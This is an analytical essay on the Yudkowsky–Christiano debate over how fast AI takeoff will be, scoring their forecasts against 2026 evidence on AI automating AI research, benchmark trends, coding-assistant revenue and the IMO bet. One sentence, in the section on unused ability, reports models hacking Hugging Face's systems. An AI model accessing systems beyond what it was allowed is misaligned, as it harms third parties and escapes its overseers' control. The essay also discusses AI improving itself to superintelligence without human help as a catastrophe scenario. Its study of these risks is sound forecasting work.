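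AI could also overtake people at AI research unusually early if it had a special talent for it. Yudkowsky's older writing suggested that it might, because humans did not evolve to program and are bad at it relative to their general intelligence. Christiano has since argued that AI research is one job among many. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he said he had made up the range. He also pointed out that AI systems that write code had learned to do it much as people do, with similar tools, rather than through a sense for programs that people lack.

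People who expect a fast takeoff can also accept a crossover. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word for the point at which much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, he expected effort to increase faster after this point because smarter machines are better at making themselves smarter. He also thought further improvement would probably become less difficult, and concluded that takeoff would be fast or moderate by his own definitions. His forecast belongs near or above the top row of the table of doublings.

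### What counts as twice as fast?

Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that "roughly as fast as the humans" had a short translation into his own way of thinking. He asked when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how quickly human researchers improve their AI systems each year. Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of that improvement. He had an intuition that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but admitted he could not say what had been faster.

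Christiano suggested two measures that he predicted Yudkowsky would dislike. One is how quickly the amount of computing needed for a task falls. The other is how quickly results in a field improve, or revenue rises, if investment stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano accepted that combining many tasks into one measure that people care about might be the hard part.

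I think Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against forecasts based on the crossover than against the crossover's existence. A crossover can happen even if nobody can measure how fast AI is improving. But Christiano wants to use the rate of progress at the crossover to estimate how long takeoff will last, so he needs a way to measure that rate. If one measure shows AI doubling every year and another every month, his method gives two very different forecasts.

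Yudkowsky's other objection was about bottlenecks. He asked whether the condition would be met if an old, narrow AI helped lay out a chip, and researchers using the chip then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said the entire field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks occur in practice. Yudkowsky replied that a human gatekeeper could then prevent the condition from ever being met, and under Christiano's claim, no foom could happen. Christiano agreed that he would be wrong in that case.

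Such bottlenecks limit how much a project can speed up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for people who can't work any faster, speeding up the rest can't make the project more than twice as fast. If the waiting takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Yudkowsky's example of journal editors is a poor one, because AI companies don't wait for them. His more serious point is that people might build a powerful prototype without first using AI to automate much AI research, because earlier versions were no good at it or large companies had not adopted them. The prototype could then improve itself even though the field as a whole had never doubled its speed. Christiano said it was fine if the AI worked alone, but he expected its speed to pass through the human level.

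### Unused ability and the removal of people

Christiano had conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely in only one case, where people refused to use AI in AI research and then suddenly started. His series also shows how large the resulting jump could be. Suppose AI has become good enough to make research eight times as fast, but a rule prevents researchers from using it. Once the rule is lifted, the first three doublings happen at once, and the rest take 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, for a total of three months instead of a year or two.

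A pause in AI development creates this danger if companies keep training better systems but don't let them do research, because unused ability then builds up. If they stop training as well, much less builds up, although better chips may still accumulate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause in training is not the kind of restraint Christiano had in mind.

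A related worry is that output might jump when the last human leaves a process. Christiano expects people to contribute little by then, but Yudkowsky replies that human involvement in Go did not end that way.

Christiano's claim is reasonable where developers are free to remove people from the process. If a person's check takes a week and adds little, a company under competitive pressure will drop it before it delays everything else. The claim fails if people have to stay for other reasons, such as the law or safety. If AI has made everything else almost instantaneous but a compulsory human check still takes 5% of the original research time, research runs at about 20 times its old speed. Removing the check could then make it hundreds of times faster.

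A company that watches only for full automation could also miss most of the acceleration. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the overall argument in the AI company Anthropic's February 2026 risk report misses the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

### How much AI was contributing by 2026

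In 2021, Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research on AI sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and "hence doesn't happen", though he did not want to be definite until he understood what it meant. Christiano said AI would automate the research gradually, before that point. By 2026, a good deal of partial automation had happened.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which describes how the company uses its AI model, Claude, to develop later versions.

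| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code it adopts that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, against low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines of code, not their importance |
| Code adopted per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic |
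| Research staff's estimates of their own output | 4 times what it would be without AI (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower |
| Speeding up a small training program | About 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026 | Depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Uses only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

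These figures support Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes first. Claude is superhuman at some parts of the work, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program even four times as fast. It is much weaker at deciding what to do. When Anthropic repeated the last test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, another copy of Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

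These estimates are weaker evidence of whether AI has reached Christiano's first doubling. A researcher who produces four times as much may still wait just as long for computers to run the experiments. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their tools were much weaker than those of 2026, but the trial shows how wrong such estimates can be.

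Anthropic offers another example of Amdahl's law. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now checks proposed changes too. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the development work while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. It expects efficiency gains to compound even if Claude never acquires good judgement about research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is close to Christiano's picture of many small contributions, though Anthropic does not rule out AI that builds its own successors without people.

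In September, Anthropic published a new index of how much of its research and development AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements that could help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* sets out the levels that matter most:

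- At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two of the company's caveats, that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

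The rise was very fast, but the scale may exaggerate how sudden it was. A task that Claude can almost complete from a general instruction counts as AL3, and a slight improvement can move it to AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, steady improvement could have moved them up at about the same time.

The index does not measure speed either. Suppose "26% of the work" means 26% of the time it used to take, and that this part now takes no time. If nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead made 90% of the work four times as fast, research would be about three times as fast. Both cases are consistent with the published figures, and Christiano's first doubling lies between these two speeds.

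OpenAI is trying to automate research too. In 2025 it set a goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026, and it published an update on its efforts early that month, as Ghaffary reports.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate the acceleration directly, drawing on extensive access to the company. The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to protect information that could help its competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis was evidently a good one, since people with access to a company's internal records still struggle to agree on an answer. The secrecy also makes it harder for everyone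 else to see even a gradual crossover coming.

None of the published figures estimates the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's analogy. Estimating it would require letting an AI improve itself without help and checking whether each improvement led to more than one other. The closest experiment in *When AI builds itself* gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The agents made a real improvement in a small setting,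 but it did not produce a better Claude that could look for the next improvement.

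## The predictions each view made, and how they have fared

In his commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that it persuaded the same sort of people whom AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had caught unprepared. In the log of their live conversation, Christiano objected that you can't claim events vindicated you and surprised your opponents unless you can "say something in advance about what you expect to happen".

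Early in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims were about the end of the process. He compared AI to something rising through the atmosphere, where the ride is turbulent until it gets above the air. He thought minds as early in their development as ours could do all kinds of weird things, so he didn't expect to foresee much about the next few years. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement that made no difference to near-term forecasts, but that Yudkowsky should then not claim that his own view predicts well or that the opposing view predicts badly.

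### Why bets were hard to agree on

Christiano wanted to use money as the measure, because a system that people care about can usually earn a lot of it. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent even very capable AI from earning much, which ruled out most of the bets that would have been easy to write down.

Timing was another problem, because the events Yudkowsky was most confident about would come just before the end of the world, when winning a bet would be of little use. Christiano joked that by then Yudkowsky would already have all the credit he needed. Yudkowsky said that hearing, six months before the end, that he was right would still have some tiny value.

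Yudkowsky also spread his probability over more outcomes. Suppose Christiano gives each of several surprising jumps a 10% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 20%. Each jump that happens favours Yudkowsky by two to one, while each one that fails to happen favours Christiano by 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125 to one. About six jumps that fail to happen therefore cancel out one that does. Scoring the two men fairly requires a list of possible jumps written in advance, so that the ones that don't happen are counted too.

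This problem arose again when Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. It scored nearly three times as high as the previous best method on the same amount of data. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view. He wanted to know how much more data the older methods would need to catch up, and the writer Gwern guessed about four times as much. Christiano answered that the field had probably improved fourfold and twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain was hardly shocking. He said that citing isolated events to which he would have given, say, a 10% chance would not do much to refute his view, and he thought this one had been more likely than that.

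Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would seriously challenge his view before it was obvious that the end was near. Christiano named big AI applications that came from clever insights in fields where few people were working. Yudkowsky still found it hard to pick a future event as a test, and complained that whenever he tried, he was told that today's world was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. The largest applications since then, chatbots and coding assistants, came from language modelling, which was already attracting heavy investment, so Christiano's view has held up on the test he named.

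### Coding assistants and their income

Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before the end. In September 2021 he thought Codex was a radically better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He guessed that its income would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year, then double every year.

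Yudkowsky expected Codex to improve in various jumps over the years and to attract imitators. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's description. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would exceed some figure, because he would be surprised by big jumps in value but not by commercial failures. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier", but they never settled how to tell the difference.

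Codex first reached a wide market through GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft began selling in June 2022. The table compares Christiano's curve, starting at $10 million that summer, with figures for later products. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Code and the start-up Anysphere's Cursor are annualised, meaning the companies scaled recent income up to a full year. No auditor has published a check of these figures.

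| Date | Christiano's curve | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $10 million | Copilot: 400,000 subscribers in its first month, worth at most $48 million a year at $10 a month |
| January 2025 | $60 million | Cursor: $100 million |
| November 2025 | $110 million | Cursor: over $1 billion; Claude Code: $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $130 million | Claude Code: over $2.5 billion |

By early 2026, Claude Code alone was earning about 20 times as much as Christiano's curve implied for the whole technology. (Copilot's starting income was below $48 million, since some subscribers were on free trials and did not stay.) Christiano had offered the numbers as a rough illustration, but he would have lost any bet that income would stay within them.

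It is harder to judge whether the growth has been smooth. Cursor's income grew at least tenfold in ten months, and Claude Code reached $1 billion a year within about six months of its general release. That looks abrupt compared with a curve that doubles annually. But programmers had already been paying for Copilot for years, and several companies were selling similar tools. Christiano had also said that usefulness would rise smoothly, but in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release products. Yudkowsky had warned of the opposite problem, that competition can keep a company's income far below the value its product creates.

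ChatGPT is perhaps a better example of an application that jumped "from no value to massive value", which Christiano said Yudkowsky ought to predict. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at $28 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and at an annualised $1.6 billion by the end of 2023. The model behind it was only modestly better than one OpenAI had already been selling to developers. This fits Yudkowsky's point that smooth technical progress can produce a sudden visible effect, as well as Christiano's expectation that the technology would exist, and earn a little, before it became a big deal.

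### How quickly AI passes through the human range

Early in the live conversation, Christiano predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better, though he doubted they could turn this difference into a bet. He gave no number for "slowly", but elsewhere he expected AI to take about a year to double its impact once it matched human output.

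Progress in mathematics is a reasonable test. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% of a sample right, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. The best language model then got about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a subset of the problems in September 2024. So AI took a little over two years to go from roughly the student's level to above the medallist's.

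That is slow compared with the sudden ascent Yudkowsky expects at the end, but very fast compared with chess, where programs took about thirty years to go from amateur play to beating the world champion. It was also much faster than most people had forecast. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's work on the Mathematical Olympiad, recalled predicting in 2021 that models would reach 30% by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

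The result slightly favours Christiano, because the models spent long enough in the human range for people to watch them improve. But the evidence is weak, because Yudkowsky had not committed himself to faster progress through that range on ordinary tests, and because two years gives much less warning than thirty.

### Trends in general capability

Models may reach the maximum score on a single-subject test just as they become interesting. METR instead estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The table uses values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except for the last, which METR published later. The final column gives the average doubling time since the row above.

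| Model | Release | Length of task | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2 |

METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since the start of 2024. The uncertainty around each model's estimate is large, and the intervals between models are uneven, as one would expect when a few companies release them at irregular times. Progress has accelerated, but no single model has suddenly moved from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take months.

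The measure has serious limits. Most of the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas people at work have to deal with vague instructions and with other people. A model that fails half the time may also be of little use for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A sudden jump beyond that point might therefore not show up in the series.

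Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work by combining many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later.

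The change is a bend in the curve, much smaller than a discontinuity like AlphaGo's. Christiano eventually estimated that AlphaGo was worth about ten years of earlier progress. At Epoch's earlier rate, a jump that large would add about 80 points to the index in a single release, but the index rose only 41 points in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch's index averages many tests, so it will look smoother than any one of them. A point on the index also has no fixed practical meaning. Near the top, ten points may be the difference between an assistant that helps its user and one that can replace them. Epoch also has to keep adding harder tests as models reach the maximum scores on the old ones. Yudkowsky similarly suspected that Elo ratings might not measure quite the same thing once programs were far above human level.

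Both trends, including the acceleration, fit Christiano's forecast of continuous improvement. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than they might seem, because he had no strong expectation about such graphs and had said the decisive system might not produce a big jump on existing tasks. But a view that gives more probability to jumps should lose a little credibility each time a new model lands near the trend.

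### Nvidia

Christiano's clearest financial prediction was about Nvidia. He expected rivals to erode its tenfold markup and buyers to eventually move away from graphics processors, its type of chip. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, though they might still do well in a general boom. He had already bet his own money on this over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%. He said he liked the bet even more for the next year.

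Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction. He said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but asked him to name the other companies. Christiano suggested TSMC, and Yudkowsky pointed out that comparing two shares is very noisy and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the result.

Christiano's prediction held for the first year, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third. It then failed badly. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth roughly eight times as much as on the day of the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times as much. Nvidia's revenue was $6.5 billion in the last quarter it reported before the conversation. It was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*.

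The markup also persisted. In 2023 Nvidia's leading AI chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, and analysts at Raymond James estimated that it cost about $3,300 to make. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to about 75% three years later. Across the whole company, prices rose from nearly three times direct costs to about four times.

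Christiano may yet be right that the lead will not last. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have become serious competitors, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Christiano set no deadline for the loss of the markup, but "over the coming years" would normally include the next five. The failed prediction counts against his claim that rivals quickly compete away a large profit, but it has little bearing on whether AI takes off suddenly. Yudkowsky earns no direct credit because he made no prediction, although he had asked how such a markup fitted Christiano's view.

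### Self-driving cars, translation and companions

Christiano expected self-driving cars to be in wide use before any world-ending AI. In November 2021 he gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving by 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American cities by then. These odds implied about a 60% chance (two thirds times nine tenths) that neither company would succeed, and neither did.

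Waymo has expanded steadily since. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its business is still small next to Uber's, which arranged about 38 million trips a day worldwide in late 2025. At the start of 2026, nobody could buy a car able to drive itself everywhere without supervision. It is still unclear whether self-driving cars will be in wide use before the most powerful AI arrives, and the sooner that AI arrives, the less likely Christiano's forecast is to come true.

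Yudkowsky also asked whether, in 2024, he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median prediction was real-time translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual typist's. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead and the whole field to earn only tens of millions of dollars a year. He also expected the method to be boring, a big language model with some extra training. Yudkowsky agreed that the market would probably not be very profitable. He suspected that GPT-3 already contained enough knowledge of language for excellent translation, if somebody could find a way to use it.

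Large language models did become excellent translators, at least between widely used languages, without a dramatic invention in translation itself. Google did not lead in the way Christiano expected. In the field's main annual competition in 2024, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners for most of the language pairs. The result does little to support either man's broader view, because both had expected good translation to come about in roughly this way.

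Yudkowsky's most colourful forecast was for a world without AGI in 2031. He pictured self-driving cars, "super Codex", and anime girlfriends powered by GPT-6, which would be a $100 billion industry and cause an increasingly loud moral panic. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI gave its chatbot an anime companion, and regulators and parents have become alarmed about companion chatbots in general. The industry's revenue is still far below $100 billion, but the forecast has five years left.

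### The Mathematical Olympiad

Both men gave a probability for only one forecast, which concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and each problem is worth seven points. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of the bet, following an online exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky would be right if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest won a gold medal under the contest's time limits.

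Christiano gave an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the single hardest problem, normally the sixth, for which Yudkowsky gave no number. They bet "epistemic credit" rather than money. Since Yudkowsky thought gold twice as likely, he would gain a factor of two, or one bit, if an AI won it. If none did, Christiano would gain a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky was far too strong a response to a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to update much.

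Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. It would suggest to him that social factors and engineering effort limit takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling does. If the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, his views would shift in the same direction, but somewhat less.

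Christiano also explained why the bet was a poor test of his view. Few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so there was practically no trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving was not economically important either, so he had no reason to expect the heavy early investment that his view predicts elsewhere.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the wager, Christiano later explained how he would judge the result. By then he cared only about the 2025 contest. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or a formal computer language, and the AI could draft many proofs as long as it chose one to submit. A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best, or adjust its system after seeing the problems.

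He also looked back at his forecast, recalling that he had first thought an IMO gold was significantly more than five years away. Within a week he raised his probability to 8% after looking at old problems and at how few points a medal sometimes requires. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. But progress in mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in an easy year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

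In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold. Each used a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English and solved the first five problems but not the sixth, a hard one in combinatorics. The IMO's president officially confirmed Google's result. OpenAI had not taken part officially, and three former medallists graded its proofs, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports.

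A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed it. An acknowledgement from either man was enough to settle it, so Yudkowsky won the wager and his one bit. Christiano had considered the failure on the sixth problem 96% likely, and by his own rule it should make him change his mind less.

Several people disputed how much the medals meant. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores depend heavily on how much time, computing and help a system gets, and declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. The third problem was unusually easy, as more than 15% of the human contestants solved it, a higher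 share than for any third problem in the previous decade. In a harder year the same models might have won only silver, and Christiano would then have won the wager.

The wager also tested when AI would reach a certain level rather than how suddenly it would get there. In 2024 a specialised Google system scored 28, enough for a silver medal, though it took up to three days on some problems, as Willison (2025) notes, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, a single general model needed neither the extra time nor the translation. That was quick progress, but the silver medal had made it foreseeable. Forecasters' median date for a gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. They had been badly wrong about the timing, as had Christiano, but the AI was improving in visible steps.

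### Growth of 10% in a year

Near the end of the live conversation, Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in some year before catastrophe. He thought this very likely but feared it might come too late to help settle their argument. Yudkowsky found such growth hard to imagine unless someone used a future GPT to flood Twitter with fake enthusiasm for building houses. He wanted to exclude a 10% rebound from a pandemic year. He said his model did not strictly rule out 10% growth, and if it clearly came from AI, he would be happy to say that it looked like the beginning of Christiano's prophecy.

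The acceleration in growth that Christiano forecast has not happened. World output grew by about 6% in 2021 as economies recovered from the pandemic, and has since grown by roughly 3% a year. This doesn't refute him, because his forecast has no date and no AI catastrophe has happened either. But each further advance in AI without faster growth makes his view somewhat less likely, because it leaves less time for growth to accelerate before the most powerful systems arrive.

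When Christiano posted the terms of the Olympiad bet in 2022, Yudkowsky replied with three outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and global output doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano said his view did not predict the first, and he expected the second only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He did offer a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance of four consecutive years above 10% before 2045.

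Christiano also suggested letting Yudkowsky collect before the world ended, as soon as four such years had become impossible. This would happen, for example, if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, since the payment would still come right before the end.

### The results side by side

In the last column of the table, Christiano or Yudkowsky gets credit only where the two expected different things, so a forecast by one can be wrong without counting in favour of the other.

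| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Income from coding assistants starts below $10 million a year and doubles yearly (Christiano); it looks jumpier (Yudkowsky) | Billions of dollars by early 2026, with growth far above the curve | Yudkowsky, modestly |
| AI passes slowly through the human range on many tasks (Christiano) | A little over two years on competition mathematics | Christiano, slightly |
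| AI improves continuously (Christiano) | Steady trends with an acceleration around 2024 | Christiano, slightly |
| Nvidia falls relative to other AI companies and loses its markup (Christiano) | Right for a year, then badly wrong | Neither |
| Self-driving cars are in wide use before world-ending AI (Christiano) | Growing services in a limited number of cities | Neither so far |
| Translation is very good by 2024 but not very profitable (both) | Largely correct, without the lead Christiano expected for Google | Neither |
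| An AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16%) | Two did, in July 2025 | Yudkowsky, by one bit |
| An AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 (Christiano 4%) | Neither gold medallist solved it | Neither |
| World output grows 10% in a year before catastrophe (Christiano) | Growth still near 3% | Neither so far |

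## What each side conceded or restated

Few of these predictions distinguished the two views, partly because Yudkowsky and Christiano kept reformulating them as they talked. Occasionally one of them conceded a point by dropping or weakening a claim. More often, one restated a claim so that the other could test it, or clarified a claim that the other had misread. Only concessions count against a view, though readers can easily mistake restatements and clarifications for them.

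### What Yudkowsky conceded

At 22:16 on 14 September, a minute after Christiano joined the chat, Yudkowsky volunteered that 2015 to 2020 had played out "to a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer" on the scale between himself and Hanson, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". In November he attributed the error to arguing with Hanson, which he thought had made him much too conservative about when powerful AI would arrive and how early it would generalise.

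Yudkowsky makes this concession about his own forecasting record, not to Christiano. It also supports his view less than he implies, because his scale combines how early AI arrives, how general it is and how suddenly it improves. GPT-3 was early and general, but not a sudden departure from GPT-2.

Yudkowsky also narrowed his argument from evolution. On 21 September he argued that early humans must have had better mental algorithms than elephants or dinosaurs, because those animals could have supported a bigger brain more easily. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who joined the discussion, pointed out that this did not show that a major innovation separated humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require one in the same way. He thought selection was smooth enough that 95% of what made human brains worth enlarging should already have existed in the last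 common ancestor of the two species. He still expected many later changes to brain circuitry, but less confidently.

The remaining 5% could still have had an enormous effect, so this doesn't refute the argument. But it leaves more room for Christiano's opinion that the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size. Christiano also conceded that he might be combining size with the algorithmic improvements that usually accompany it. He would accept a difference as large as the one between the LSTM and the transformer if Yudkowsky accepted about ten similar differences earlier. Yudkowsky had no objection to earlier differences and said he was again confused about where they disagreed.

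On economic growth, Yudkowsky mostly clarified his position. He had been very confident that output would not double over four years before the end, but later the same evening he described a scenario in which it did. In that scenario, an AI persuades voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing, output doubles, and AGI takes the whole four years to arrive. "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," he wrote. A week later he found it very plausible that a world without our restrictions on housing, medicine and migration would double its output before AGI hit it hard, though maybe not within four years. Much of his confidence that output won't double in time therefore comes from his low opinion of governments, and would remain even if weaker AI turned out to be very useful.

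Yudkowsky's most damaging admission was that he could offer little that would test his view. Near the end of the first conversation, he asked Christiano whether anything that sounded like "Eliezer's Prophecy" would be visible before the end of the world. On 21 September he said he didn't think he knew much about the period before the end. He then offered one weak prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it, as it had taken less time with Go than with chess.

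Christiano was delighted and suggested making numerical forecasts, such as how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. But he also expected this to take years rather than decades, and Yudkowsky worried that they would both end up extrapolating the same trend. That left Christiano's complaint about claims to a better track record unanswered.

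Cotra thought Yudkowsky had at least made a prediction about timing, giving a better than two-thirds chance of catastrophe by 2030. Bensinger later added a note to the log saying that this was a misunderstanding and that Yudkowsky had not made that prediction.

### How Christiano restated his thesis

Christiano's essay measured takeoff by world output, but by 23:39 on the first evening his main claim was about what earlier systems would be able to do. On 21 September he said that whether the physical economy explodes felt less central to him than what happens when AI improves its own software and how much people spend to start that process.

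Christiano then restated the claim about abilities in terms of how long an AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He expected this time to fall along "a nice graph" and guessed that it might halve every year. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that needs two years would come before one that needs two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap between them would clearly be more than two years. At Christiano's rate of halving, the gap would be about 13 years. For it to be two years, the time would have to halve roughly every eight weeks.

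Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the first AI able to reach superintelligence on its own would take to get there. Today's AI would never get there alone, so the time it needs is infinite. She thought Yudkowsky expected that time to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. I think it is the best formulation in the logs, because it allows both men to believe that progress is continuous once AI crosses that threshold. It is also very hard to test. Christiano thought nobody would build such an AI early, because it would take a big engineering project and the result would be uselessly slow.

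Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In it, people double AI's output every year until AI takes over the work, and the next doublings take six months and then three. Earlier AI has no effect on the physical economy. Every step is continuous, but the scenario would be a fast takeoff by his own test because world economic output would not double over four years beforehand. He called it "kind of unlikely but at least coherent".

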